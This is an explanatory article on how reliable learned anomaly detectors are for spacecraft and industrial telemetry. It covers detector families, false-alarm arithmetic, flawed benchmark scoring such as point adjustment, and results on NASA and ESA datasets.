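# How reliable are learned anomaly detectors for safety-critical telemetry?

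## What does a learned telemetry detector do, and in what two ways can it be wrong?

Telemetry is the stream of time-stamped readings, status flags and command records that a machine sends out for monitoring. A satellite reports temperatures, voltages, wheel speeds and thousands of other quantities, and engineers call each signal a channel. Cars, aircraft engines and factory motors produce similar streams. An anomaly detector is a program that raises an alarm when telemetry departs from normal operation, meaning any behaviour that engineers accept as fault-free. In older systems an engineer writes down what counts as normal, while a learned detector derives it from past data using a neural network or another statistical model.

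A detector is meant to find faults, which are problems in the machine itself. An anomaly is a departure of the data from normal, and it is only indirect evidence of a fault. A detector can therefore raise an alarm while the machine is healthy, or raise none while the machine is failing.

### Fixed limits

Most spacecraft operators still rely on limit checks, which are much simpler than a learned model. An engineer sets an upper and a lower limit for a channel, and software raises an alarm when a reading crosses either one. *Enhanced Telemetry Monitoring with Novelty Detection* (Martínez Heras and Donati, 2014) explains that a soft limit, which triggers a warning, usually sits inside a hard limit, which requires attention, and that the limits can change with an instrument's working mode. *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (Hundman, Constantinou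 and colleagues, 2018) attributes the method's continued wide use in aerospace partly to the fact that it needs little computation and is easy to understand. New missions use it too, including NASA's Carruthers observatory, which launched in September 2025 to image the outermost layer of Earth's atmosphere. According to *The Carruthers Mission Concept and Performance* (2026), ground software checks the observatory's telemetry against limits, and the spacecraft puts itself into a safe attitude if a reading exceeds a critical limit.

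A reading can be wrong without being extreme. In 2010 friction began to rise in a reaction wheel (a spinning wheel that turns a spacecraft) on ESA's Venus Express probe. The values climbed towards the limit without crossing it, and engineers noticed only because they were already watching the wheels closely. On XMM-Newton, ESA's X-ray telescope, a failing thermostat's temperature range began to narrow in mid-May 2009, so for a while the faulty readings were further inside the limits than the healthy ones had been. No alarm came until 13 July, when the temperature fell to 21.25 degrees.

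Martínez Heras and Donati list three further weaknesses of limits. Engineers set them on only some of the channels. Limits also produce expected alarms, such as when one radio-gain channel goes out of bounds at the start and end of every ground contact. And they need updating as a mission changes phase or the hardware ages. For example, the log at the top of the Chandra X-ray Center's *MSID Limits*, a file of limits for NASA's Chandra telescope, shows that the upper warning limit on one temperature channel was raised from 20 to 25 °C in January 2008, then to 30 °C less than three weeks later. Setting wide limits avoids this work, but *Orbital Signature Analyzer (OSA)* pointed out in 1993 that on channels that vary with time, such as those of a power system, wide limits catch only catastrophic problems.

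In *European Space Agency Dataset and Benchmark for Real-World Anomaly Detection*, Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues assembled telemetry from three ESA spacecraft and labelled 873 anomalies and unusual but harmless events in it. In 147 of them, every channel stayed within the range covered by normal data, so limits set at that range would have missed them. The share is probably higher than on a typical mission, because engineers chose these spacecraft for having anomalies that limits handle badly. In event 644, two channels drifted apart for almost ten hours, though each looked normal on its own.

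### How a learned detector works

The German Space Operations Center has used a learned detector called ATHMoS on two radar satellites since 2022. *AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations* (Helmsauer, Del Moro et al., 2025) describes the detector and illustrates the steps well.

The software first cuts the stream into windows. For these satellites a window lasts an hour and a half, about one orbit, and a new one starts every 30 minutes, which gives about 17,500 overlapping windows per channel per year. From each window the software computes features, which are numbers that summarise the signal. It then discards the obvious outliers among past windows, usually a year's worth, and fits a model to the features of the rest. When a new window arrives, the software compares it with the model and computes an anomaly score, which rises as the window looks less like the past. A score above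 a threshold counts as a detection, although ATHMoS raises its high-priority flag only once neighbouring windows give the same result.

The score measures how much new telemetry differs from past data, not whether a fault has occurred. Someone has to decide how large a difference an engineer should investigate.

### The main families

Detectors differ chiefly in how they produce the score.

Forecasting detectors predict the next readings and score the error. Hundman and colleagues, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, fitted a separate LSTM (a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from step to step) to each channel of the soil-moisture satellite SMAP and the Mars rover Curiosity. The network takes the channel's last 250 values and a record of commands sent to the spacecraft, and predicts the next value. The error is the absolute difference between the prediction and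 the reading. The software smooths the errors over time, because even healthy signals jump abruptly and forecasts rarely match the jumps exactly. It then flags stretches where the smoothed error is unusually high. Unlike fixed limits, this method can detect a value that is within the normal range but unexpected given the previous 250.

Reconstruction detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild it. Petsche, Marcantonio and colleagues, in *A Neural Network Autoassociator for Induction Motor Failure Prediction*, built one at Siemens in the 1990s for electric motors. It passed about 320 numbers describing the spectrum of the motor's current through 20 hidden units, and the anomaly score was the sum of squared differences between input and output. Later systems differ mostly in the network and in how they average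 the error. Moon, Kohrt and colleagues, in *Postprocessing of Autoencoder Reconstruction Error for Detection and Diagnostics of Faults*, average the absolute error over 30 successive measurements of each of nine vehicle signals. The method relies on a network trained only on healthy data rebuilding faulty data badly, which training does not guarantee.

Density and distance methods, which need no neural network, represent each window as a point in a space of features and measure how far it lies from the points of normal operation. For XMM-Newton, Martínez Heras and Donati reduced each 48-hour orbit of a channel to four numbers (average, standard deviation, maximum and minimum), measured the Euclidean distance between orbits, and converted the result into a probability of being new, adjusting for how tightly the neighbouring points cluster. Their program, fitted to data from January–March 2009,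 flagged the failing thermostat two months before the limit alarm. Because it examined one channel at a time, it would have missed two channels drifting apart if each looked normal by itself. ATHMoS also compares windows with their nearest neighbours. An isolation forest instead splits the data at random many times and scores a point as anomalous if few splits are needed to separate it from the rest.

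Unlike the other detectors, supervised classifiers train on labelled examples of faults as well as of normal operation, and they output the probability of a fault directly. In *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026) trained three neural networks as classifiers on the ESA data and compared them with two statistical methods that use no labels. All three networks beat both statistical methods when the input was all the channels of one spacecraft, but one of the statistical methods had the best combined score when the input was only six channels.

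Detectors from different families can give different results on the same data. *Enhancing Machine Learning Analysis of Satellite HKTM* (Trollope, Van Der Steichel and colleagues, 2025) compared a nearest-neighbour detector with an autoencoder on Sentinel-3, a European ocean-monitoring mission, giving both the same four numbers per orbit. On one channel, the average dropped while the minimum and maximum stayed the same, a change that limit checks would miss. The nearest-neighbour detector flagged every orbit with the lower average, while the autoencoder flagged only one. The engineers suspected the training data but were not certain of the cause.

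### Why most detectors train on normal data only

Most detectors ignore labels, even though classifiers do well with them, mainly because labels are scarce. The ESA collection holds about 2.3 billion data points and 157 anomalies, and few missions have anything as thorough. Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, note that operators rarely have labelled past anomalies.

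Training on faults from one machine may also be little help in recognizing faults in another. The Siemens team first trained a classifier on a motor in four conditions: healthy, unbalanced, with a broken rotor bar, and with a hole in a bearing race. It was right 92 to 100% of the time on new data from the same motor, depending on the inputs, but 25 to 55% of the time on a second motor, which the team put at about chance. A monitor that has to work before a motor has ever failed has no examples of that motor's faults to train on, so the team turned to the autoencoder. Martínez Heras and Donati add that the anomalies that hurt operations most are generally those happening for the first time, and a classifier can identify only the types in its training set.

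In normal-only training, which many papers call semi-supervised or one-class detection, engineers choose stretches of data they believe to be fault-free, and the detector flags whatever fits them badly. An alternative is to train on all the data, unlabelled, and assume that faults are rare enough not to matter, but a fault that has recurred several times may then pass as normal. Normal-only training avoids this problem, but it scores harmless new behaviour as high as a fault. For that reason, Martínez Heras and Donati called their program a novelty detector and left flight engineers to judge whether the behaviour it flagged was a fault.

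### False alarms, missed faults and the rates that describe them

A false alarm, or false positive, is an alarm during normal operation. A missed fault, or false negative, is a fault that raises no alarm. These definitions are harder to apply to rare nominal events, which are unusual but harmless occurrences such as manoeuvres or calibrations. Kotowski and colleagues class a spacecraft reset as a rare nominal event if a command caused it and as an anomaly if none did, even though the two may look alike in the telemetry. ESA's engineers would tolerate an alarm the first time each kind of rare nominal event occurs, but not after that. Trollope and colleagues call such alarms "paranoid" detections and prefer not to count them as errors of the algorithm, since the data are new, but they are still false alarms for the engineer who has to investigate them.

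Four rates follow from counting windows:

- The false-alarm rate is the share of normal windows that raise an alarm.
- The miss rate is the share of faulty windows that raise none.
- Recall is the share of faulty windows that do raise an alarm, so it equals one minus the miss rate.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are real.

Published scores often count whole fault events instead of windows. Either way, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. With the threshold at zero, the Siemens detector classified every healthy motor as faulty. As the threshold rose, it raised fewer false alarms but missed more faults.

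Neither precision nor recall means much alone. On the six-channel ESA test, one of the networks that Nguyen and colleagues trained had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.01, so most of its alarms were right but it missed about 99% of the labelled events. A statistical method on the same channels caught 46% of the events, but its precision was 0.002, meaning roughly one alarm in 500 was real.

### Why rare faults make most alarms false

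Suppose a detector with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% checks 100,000 windows, of which 100 are faulty.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty windows | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Normal windows | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The detector catches 90 of the 100 faulty windows. It also raises an alarm on 1% of the 99,900 normal ones, which makes 999 false alarms. Precision is 90 divided by 1,089, or about 8%, so an engineer who investigates every alarm will find nothing wrong eleven times out of twelve. In general, if *p* is the share of windows that are faulty, *R* the recall and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

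precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

When *p* is small, precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate *F*. Raising recall to 100% would lift precision only to about 9%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%, and for nine in ten to be real, to 0.01%. Overall accuracy hides this problem. The detector classifies 99% of windows correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would score 99.9%.

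Real monitoring multiplies the numbers. ATHMoS covers more than 1,000 channels, each producing 48 windows a day. At a false-alarm rate of 1% that would mean about 480 false alarms daily. (This is arithmetic, not a measurement of ATHMoS, and because the windows overlap, many of those alarms would be repeats of one another.)

Faulty examples are scarce compared with normal ones, which is called class imbalance. Regime imbalance occurs within the normal data. A machine spends most of its time in a few operating regimes, such as idling or steady cruising, so the model has few examples of start-ups, manoeuvres and other brief regimes to learn from.

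### What each error costs

A false alarm wastes an engineer's time and, more seriously, reduces trust in the detector. Hundman and colleagues tested their detector with SMAP's operators in October 2017, monitoring over 700 channels. It found several confirmed anomalies, but its false alarm rate was a major obstacle to using it in the regular review of telemetry. In their experience, having to investigate even a couple of false alarms can put users off.

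Engineers who have lost trust in a detector may ignore a correct alarm and miss a real fault. In November 2020 a temperature sensor on the outside of the satellite Sentinel-3A began giving wrong values, apparently because it had come loose. Applied to the recorded data, the nearest-neighbour detector flags the change from the start, whereas the fault became obvious only on 16 May 2022. Trollope and colleagues doubt that the early warning would have helped. The readings soon returned to their seasonal pattern, so engineers used to harmless detections would probably have ignored the flags. They might also have added the bad readings to the training data, which would have stopped the detector from flagging similar ones later. This is a judgement about a hypothetical, but it comes from the team that would have had to decide how to respond.

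XMM-Newton also provides an example of a missed fault. One of its reaction wheels developed extra friction, possibly from too little lubricant, and the existing monitoring detected it late. Martínez Heras and Donati fitted their program to data from May 2005, before the trouble, and ran it on data from May 2010, where it flagged the wheel's torque. They concluded that earlier detection would have allowed earlier relubrication and could have saved the wheel. But the test was done in hindsight, when people already knew which of some 2,000 channels to examine, and it doesn't show how many healthy channels the program would have flagged on the same days.

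## How are the errors counted, and why are many published scores misleading?

Researchers score a detector by running it on recorded telemetry with labelled faults and comparing its alarms with the labels. They may count a three-hour fault as one fault or as thousands of faulty readings. This choice can change the same detector's score from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

### Counting time points and counting events

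Point-wise counting treats every time step as a separate test. A flagged step inside a labelled fault is a true positive, a flagged step outside one is a false positive, and an unflagged step inside a fault is a false negative. Most papers then combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low whenever either of the two is low.

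Long faults dominate a point-wise score. SWaT, one of the most widely used industrial test sets, comes from a scaled-down water treatment plant that researchers attacked while recording its data. Sehili and Zhang (2023), in *Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, count 35 attacks in the test data. The median attack lasts 450 points, but one lasts about 35,000 and is also the easiest to detect. A detector that found only that attack would still have a point-wise recall of roughly 65%.

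The F1 score also depends on how much of the test data is faulty. A detector that catches 99% of faulty points and raises an alarm on 5% of normal ones has an F1 of 0.95 on a test set with 10,000 normal and 5,000 faulty points. With the same normal points but only 1,000 faulty ones, its F1 drops to 0.80, and with 100 it drops to 0.28. F1 scores from different datasets are therefore hard to compare.

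Event-wise counting treats each labelled fault as one event, however long it lasts. The detector finds the event if any of its alarms overlaps it, and an unbroken run of flagged points that overlaps no event is one false alarm. Spacecraft engineers prefer this method because they have to investigate each alarm. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024), in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, add that engineers usually need only an approximate location, and that a short anomaly can matter more than a long one, which is easier to spot by eye. In their dataset, a series of short attitude disturbances with a single cause counts as one event.

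### Point adjustment

Many papers use a hybrid of the two called point adjustment. The researcher marks every point of a labelled fault as detected if the detector flags at least one of them, then computes precision, recall and F1 point by point. Xu and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for web applications because they reasoned that one alert during a fault is enough for an operator to act.

That may be true of the operator, but it does not justify scoring that credits one lucky flag with detecting hundreds of points while counting a one-point false alarm as only one error.

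Suppose a recording has 5,000 points, including one fault that lasts 500 points. A program ignores the data and flags 50 points at random. On average, five land inside the fault and 45 outside it.

| Way of counting | Found | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-wise | 5 of 500 points | 45 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Point-adjusted | 500 of 500 points | 45 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
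| Event-wise | 1 of 1 event | 45 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The chance that at least one of the 50 flags hits the fault is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, so random flagging almost always gets the high score. This depends on the fault being long. If the recording has 500 points and the fault 50, flagging 1% of the points at random finds the fault only 41% of the time, but 26 random flags give a 93% chance of an adjusted F1 of at least 0.8. Sehili and Zhang, who worked out these probabilities, also tested random flagging on real data. Flagging 1,000 random points gave an average adjusted F1 of about 0.95 on SWaT and on WADI, a similar testbed for water distribution.

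### Random scores and untrained networks

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) proved that random scores can reach an adjusted F1 close to 1. The adjustment counts every point in a fault as detected if at least one of them is flagged. If each time point gets a random score between 0 and 1, and points scoring above a threshold δ are flagged, the chance that a fault *L* points long contains no flagged point is δᴸ, which shrinks towards zero as *L* grows. For a 5,000-point fault and a threshold of 0.999, that chance is under 1%, yet only one normal point in 1,000 is flagged. Faults in the common benchmarks generally last between 100 and 5,000 points. The adjustment also cannot lower a score, because it adds true positives without changing the number of false positives.

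The team then compared seven published neural-network detectors with a random score and an untrained network on five public datasets. Two came from the water testbeds, and a third, SMD, contains readings from 28 server machines. The other two, MSL and SMAP, are the telemetry datasets that Hundman and colleagues had released with their own detector. MSL comes from the Curiosity rover and SMAP from the soil-moisture satellite.

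| Dataset | Best of seven detectors, adjusted F1 | Random score, adjusted F1 | Best of seven detectors, plain F1 | Untrained network, plain F1 | Random score, plain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.935 | 0.969 | 0.810 | 0.789 | 0.216 |
| WADI | 0.855 | 0.965 | 0.570 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| MSL | 0.927 | 0.931 | 0.217 | 0.236 | 0.190 |
| SMAP | 0.942 | 0.961 | 0.333 | 0.229 | 0.227 |
| SMD | 0.944 | 0.804 | 0.529 | 0.466 | 0.080 |

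With point adjustment, the random score outscored all seven detectors on four of the five datasets. The exception was SMD, where the faults are short, with an average length of 90 points. Without adjustment, the random score did badly on all five datasets.

The untrained network is a harder baseline to beat. With small random weights, a network's output is close to zero whatever the input, so its reconstruction error is roughly the size of the readings, and it works like a crude limit check. GDN, a detector that learns how sensors relate to one another, had a higher plain F1 than the untrained network on four of the five datasets. None of the other six detectors did so on more than one. All of these scores are probably on the high side, because Kim and colleagues used the threshold that gave the best result on the test data, which an operator wouldn't have in advance.

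The MSL row shows how misleading adjustment can be. About 10.5% of the test points in MSL are labelled as faults, so a program that flagged every point would have a precision of 0.105, a recall of 1 and a plain F1 of 0.190, the same F1 as the random score. The best of the seven detectors had a plain F1 of 0.217, but with adjustment the best score was 0.927.

Point adjustment can also give a high score to a detector that would raise mostly false alarms in a control room. Sehili and Zhang reran Anomaly Transformer, which its developers had evaluated only with point adjustment, and got an adjusted F1 of 0.97 on SWaT. It flagged 4,097 points at almost regular intervals, one every 110 seconds on average for about five days. Of these, 473 fell inside attacks and 3,624 outside. Untrained versions of the models they tested scored essentially as well with point adjustment.

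As a compromise, Kim and colleagues proposed applying the adjustment only when the detector has flagged more than K% of a fault's points. They kept some adjustment because plain F1 can be too harsh, since labels often mark a whole period as faulty even though parts of it look normal. K = 0 gives the adjusted F1 and K = 100 the plain one. Averaged over all values of K on SWaT, F1 was 0.88 for a trained network and 0.41 for the random score.

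### Flaws in the test data

In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) raised four objections to the most popular public datasets, including SMAP and MSL, and argued that much of the field's apparent progress might be an illusion.

"Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks Are Flawed and Are Creating the Illusion of ..." calls many of the faults trivial, meaning that one line of standard MATLAB code, using only basic functions such as a mean or a difference, can separate the fault from the rest of the data. In about half of the NASA examples, the values change by many orders of magnitude. In others, a varying signal suddenly becomes constant, which a check for three equal values in a row would catch. Perhaps 10% are mildly challenging. These NASA figures are the paper's rough estimates. Its systematic count was on a Yahoo benchmark, where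 one-liners solved 316 of 367 series, using constants in the code that were chosen to work on each series. This shows that the faults are easy to separate once someone knows where they are, but not that a one-line detector would work on a new machine.

The proportion of faulty data is also unrealistically high. In the NASA channels D-2, M-1 and M-2, a single continuous fault covers more than half of the test data, and in about a dozen others it covers at least a third. Real machines are rarely faulty for that long, and a high share of faulty data raises precision, as the formula in the previous section shows.

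Some labels look wrong. Channel G-1 from Curiosity has one labelled fault, in which the signal freezes, but the signal also freezes in nearly the same way at two other times that are not labelled. A detector that flagged all three would score worse than one that flagged only the labelled freeze. Wu and Keogh concede that NASA may have had information they lacked. SWaT's publishers supply both a label column and a separate list of attack times, and Sehili and Zhang found that the two do not match.

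Their last objection is that faults tend to come at the end of a recording, since many machines run until they fail. A program that always flagged the final point would then score well. The evidence is thinner for NASA's data, because Wu and Keogh's plot shows Yahoo's data.

Kotowski and colleagues accept all four criticisms of SMAP and MSL, and built the ESA dataset partly to avoid them. Others dispute some of the criticisms. Sehili and Zhang point out that a test set needs plenty of anomalies to measure anything reliably, and worry about density only when the training data also include many labelled faults. Liu and Paparrizos, in *The Elephant in the Room*, argue that easy anomalies can stay because it is useful to know when a sophisticated detector fails on them. They also criticise Wu and Keogh's replacement archive for having exactly one labelled anomaly in each series, since real recordings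 often have several.

No detector in the comparison above had a plain F1 higher than 0.333 on SMAP or MSL, which is odd if these datasets are so easy. Kim and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of real data and to unlabelled anomalies in the training set. Wrong labels would also lower scores, and plain F1 penalizes a detector for every point of a long fault that it misses. A one-liner has an easier task because it only has to suit one channel. Whatever the causes, neither a high nor a low score on these two datasets is good evidence about a detector.

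A dataset with many channels can be a poor test of whether a detector models the relationships between them. Liu and Paparrizos found that in some such datasets only a few channels, often just one, help to reveal the anomalies. A detector appears to need little modelling of these relationships to score well on SWaT, at least by plain F1. Kim and colleagues' simplest baseline, which used the size of the raw readings with no model, scored 0.781 there, and the best detector scored 0.810. The gap was wider on WADI, where the baseline scored 0.353 and the best detector, GDN, which does model the relationships, scored 0.570.

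### The corrected event-wise score

Event-wise counting can also mislead, because it gives perfect precision and recall to a detector that flags every moment. Such a detector raises one continuous alarm, which overlaps every fault and so doesn't count as false. On SWaT, at the threshold that gave its best plain F1, Anomaly Transformer flagged nearly everything and was therefore credited with finding all 35 attacks with no false alarms.

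Sehili and Zhang closed the loophole by multiplying precision by the share of normal data that the detector leaves unflagged. Kotowski and colleagues adopted the correction for the ESA benchmark:

Prₑ = TPₑ / (TPₑ + FPₑ) × (1 − FPₜ / Nₜ)

- Prₑ is the corrected event-wise precision.
- TPₑ is the number of labelled events that at least one alarm overlaps.
- FPₑ is the number of alarms that overlap no event.
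- FPₜ is the total time the detector spends in alarm during normal operation.
- Nₜ is the total duration of normal operation.

The ESA version measures time instead of counting samples because spacecraft channels report at irregular intervals. For a detector that flags everything, FPₑ is 0, so the first factor is 1, but FPₜ equals Nₜ, so the second factor and the precision are both 0. For the random program in the worked example, the 45 false alarms reduce the first factor to 1/46. The second factor is 0.99, which barely changes the result, and the corrected precision is about 0.02.

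Event-wise recall needs no correction. It is Recₑ = TPₑ / (TPₑ + FNₑ), where FNₑ is the number of events that no alarm overlaps. The benchmark combines the two as

Fᵦ = (1 + β²) × Prₑ × Recₑ / (β² × Prₑ + Recₑ).

The number β sets how much recall matters relative to precision, and β = 1 gives the ordinary F1. The ESA team follows Hundman and colleagues in using 0.5, which gives precision more weight. A detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 gets an F0.5 of 0.78, while one with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.9 gets 0.55. Both have an F1 of 0.64. The random program gets 0.03.

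This choice of β reflects the problems that false alarms cause, described in the previous section. It is a judgement about spacecraft operations, where engineers on the ground have time to investigate an alarm. A β above 1 might be reasonable for monitoring a machine in which a missed fault could kill people.

F0.5 doesn't measure several things engineers care about, so the benchmark scores them separately. One measure penalises repeated alarms for the same fault. Another scores timing and penalises an early alarm more than a moderately late one, because engineers tend to dismiss an alarm as false if they can't yet see anything wrong.

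### What has changed since 2024

Liu and Paparrizos's 2024 benchmark, TSB-AD, contains 1,070 series from 40 datasets, which they checked for the flaws described above. They ran 40 detection methods on it and compared ten ways of scoring them. AUROC, the area under the curve of recall against false-alarm rate, can be misleadingly high when faults are rare. In one example, it reached 0.97 even though the detector missed two anomalies. Liu and Paparrizos instead recommend VUS-PR, which averages precision over all levels of recall and allows some tolerance around the edges of each fault. By that measure, a variant of principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, ranked first on single-channel data, and more than half of the top 12 methods on that data were statistical.

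VUS-PR evaluates a detector's anomaly scores across all possible thresholds, so nobody can inflate the result by tuning one. But an operator has to pick a threshold and deal with the alarms it produces. Kotowski and colleagues rejected VUS-PR for the ESA benchmark for that reason, and because it takes too long to compute on very large datasets.

Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, defined nine properties a good metric should have, such as giving a higher score to a detector that finds an extra fault, raises fewer false alarms or gives the alarm earlier. They proved that none of 37 existing metrics has all nine. Plain F1 and point-adjusted F1 each have three. The event-wise F1 that Hundman and colleagues used, without the later correction, has one. The proofs assume that the labels are correct, which Wu and Keogh's examples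 put in doubt.

They also designed two metrics that meet the nine properties. The simpler one, LARM, penalises false alarms so heavily that a detector that finds every fault but raises one false alarm scores below a detector that never raises an alarm. ALARM meets a more demanding version of the properties, but it has a setting for how many false alarms each detected fault can make up for, which is two by default. When they applied both metrics to 20 detectors on data from one server machine, most of the detectors produced so many false alarms that their performance was close to random.

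Despite the criticism, Liu and Paparrizos described point adjustment as still prevalent in 2024 and listed several recent deep-learning papers that relied on it. Sehili and Zhang found a worse case, in which a paper compared its own adjusted scores with a rival's unadjusted ones. Newer work has started to drop point adjustment. *PaAno* (2026), which introduces a new detector, uses TSB-AD without point adjustment and includes four measures that do not depend on a threshold. It still describes point adjustment as a conventional part of evaluation in the field.

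## How often do detectors err on spacecraft telemetry?

In 2018 a NASA team published a detector that was correct in seven of every eight alarms it raised. When European engineers later ran an adapted version on all the monitored channels of an ESA spacecraft, about one alarm in twenty was correct. The two tests differed in data, scoring and detector version, and the choice of data probably mattered most.

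### NASA's 2018 detector

Hundman and colleagues released their LSTM forecaster as Telemanom, and later studies often use it as a baseline. To test it on real faults, they searched the reports NASA staff had filed when something unexpected put SMAP or Curiosity at risk. They found 47 whose problem was visible in telemetry, and from these labelled 105 faulty stretches on 82 channels. For each one, they trained a network on about two days of data and tested it on the next five, from three days before the fault to two days after it.

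Telemanom flagged 84 of the 105 faults and raised 12 false alarms, for a recall of 80.0% and a precision of 87.5%. It did better on SMAP, whose operations are routine, than on Curiosity, where it missed 11 of 36 faults. The rover's activities are more varied, and some never occurred in its short training data. Telemanom caught 90% of the faults with extreme values, but only 69% of those that looked odd only in context.

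The team called its precision figure overly optimistic because the test assumed a fault every five days on every channel and left out all the channels that were behaving normally. The SMAP test produced ten false alarms in about 430,000 one-minute readings, equivalent to 300 days of data from one channel. By a rough calculation, the same rate across the roughly 700 channels in the team's SMAP pilot would mean about 23 false alarms a day, though channels without faults may produce fewer.

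False alarms hindered the pilot deployment, in which the detector processed more than a million readings a day, but the team did not publish how many there were. The team responded to the false alarms by tuning the detector towards precision and setting a minimum score on channels that raised alarms too often. NASA had already seen this problem on Space Shuttle mission STS-115, when two older detectors caught every anomaly that the engineers had identified but also flagged many harmless events.

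### The ESA benchmark

ESA's benchmark is closer to daily operations, because each detector has to monitor many channels through years of mostly healthy data. Kotowski and colleagues collected 224 channels from three spacecraft, along with records of 821 different telecommands (instructions sent from the ground). Engineers and machine-learning specialists labelled 1,430 events, of which only 157 are anomalies. The rest are 716 rare nominal events, 401 communication gaps and 156 stretches of invalid data.

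Mission 1 has 118 anomalies and 78 rare nominal events, while Mission 2 has 31 anomalies and 613 rare nominal events. The team left Mission 3 out of the benchmark because it has only eight anomalies, all trivial to detect, and many gaps in its data.

Detectors train on the first half of a mission and run on the second half, so they never use future data. The test half of Mission 1 contains 55 anomalies and 36 rare nominal events, and the test half of Mission 2 contains 9 anomalies and 352 rare nominal events. None of the detectors can tell an anomaly from a rare nominal event, so the main scores count both as events to detect.

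The team tested eight algorithms, mostly with default settings:

- A simple rule, similar to a limit check, flags any value more than three or five standard deviations from the channel's mean.
- Five statistical methods include principal components and two isolation forests, one of which scores runs of 17 successive readings instead of single ones.
- DC-VAE is a neural network that reconstructs its input.
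- Telemanom-ESA is an adapted Telemanom, in which one network forecasts all the channels. A "pruned" version discards weak alarms.

The table shows results for seven of the configurations on all monitored channels, 58 in Mission 1 and 47 in Mission 2. Precision and F0.5 are the corrected event-wise scores explained in the previous section.

| Detector | Recall, Mission 1 | Recall, Mission 2 | Precision, Mission 1 | Precision, Mission 2 | F0.5, Mission 1 | F0.5, Mission 2 |
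|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-standard-deviation rule | 0.761 | 0.992 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.003 | 0.064 |
| Principal components | 0.870 | 0.997 | <0.001 | 0.064 | <0.001 | 0.079 |
| Isolation forest | 0.967 | 0.903 | <0.001 | 0.022 | <0.001 | 0.027 |
| Windowed isolation forest | out of memory | 0.746 | – | 0.034 | – | 0.042 |
| DC-VAE (five standard deviations) | 0.804 | 0.904 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
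| Telemanom-ESA | 0.946 | 0.992 | 0.007 | 0.052 | 0.008 | 0.064 |
| Telemanom-ESA, pruned | 0.870 | 0.964 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.061 | 0.071 |

Most detectors found most of the events, but their false alarms far outnumbered their correct alarms. On Mission 1, every configuration except pruned Telemanom had a precision below 0.01, with recall between 0.76 and 0.97. The best F0.5 score was 0.061 on Mission 1 and 0.079 on Mission 2, where it came from principal components, a much simpler method than either neural network.

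Pruned Telemanom found about 80 events in the test half of Mission 1, so its precision of 0.050 means at most about 1,500 false alarms, or about four a week over the seven years of test data. The unpruned version raised up to about 12,000, or almost five a day. The real rates would be higher, because ESA disguised each mission by stretching its timeline by an undisclosed factor. Four a week might be bearable, but these alarms come from only 58 channels, and a spacecraft may have thousands.

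The recall figures probably overstate how well the detectors work, since thousands of alarms will overlap some events by chance, and a few events in Mission 1 last more than ten days.

A correct detection can still be of limited use to an engineer. When unpruned Telemanom was run on all Mission 1 channels, only about half of the channels it flagged during an event were affected. It also raised about twelve redundant alarms for every event it found, and about two-thirds of its detections began before the labelled start of the event.

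Some papers give other figures for the same benchmark. The 2024 preprint by Kotowski and colleagues covered two missions with 844 events. Its best F0.5 on all Mission 2 channels was 0.241, from the five-standard-deviation rule, which scores 0.064 in the journal version.

### Why a few channels give better scores

The benchmark also includes a small subset of channels for each mission, six in Mission 1 and eleven in Mission 2. Operators commonly monitor these channels, and engineers can analyse them without the others. Detectors score far higher on the subsets, but the scores change greatly when only true anomalies count.

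| Detector | Mission 1 F0.5, all events | Mission 1 recall, all events | Mission 1 recall, anomalies only | Mission 2 F0.5, all events | Mission 2 recall, all events | Mission 2 recall, anomalies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-standard-deviation rule | 0.253 | 0.169 | 0.241 | 0.075 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Isolation forest | <0.001 | 0.585 | 0.414 | 0.609 | 0.974 | 1.000 |
| Windowed isolation forest | <0.001 | 0.738 | 0.552 | 0.949 | 0.940 | 0.000 |
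| Telemanom-ESA | 0.178 | 0.894 | 0.931 | 0.224 | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| Telemanom-ESA, pruned | 0.786 | 0.424 | 0.862 | 0.842 | 0.540 | 0.000 |

On Mission 2, the windowed isolation forest scored 0.949 but missed every anomaly. It found about 328 of the 349 events and raised at most about 17 false alarms. The task was easy because 345 of the events were rare nominal ones, mostly large, sudden changes in the signal. The other four were anomalies, and pruned Telemanom, which had the second-highest score, missed them too. The detectors that did find the anomalies had a precision of 0.004 or less when only anomalies counted. Kotowski and colleagues advise caution with so few anomalies, and four are certainly too few to rank detectors.

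On Mission 1, by contrast, pruned Telemanom found only 42% of all events, but these included 25 of the 29 anomalies and only about three of the 36 rare nominal events. Engineers would prefer this to a detector that found every event. When only anomalies count, its precision is 0.999 and its F0.5 is 0.968, the best result for real faults in the benchmark. The team set the detector's cut-off for weak alarms by hand after looking at errors in the training data, and warns that the value may not suit other missions.

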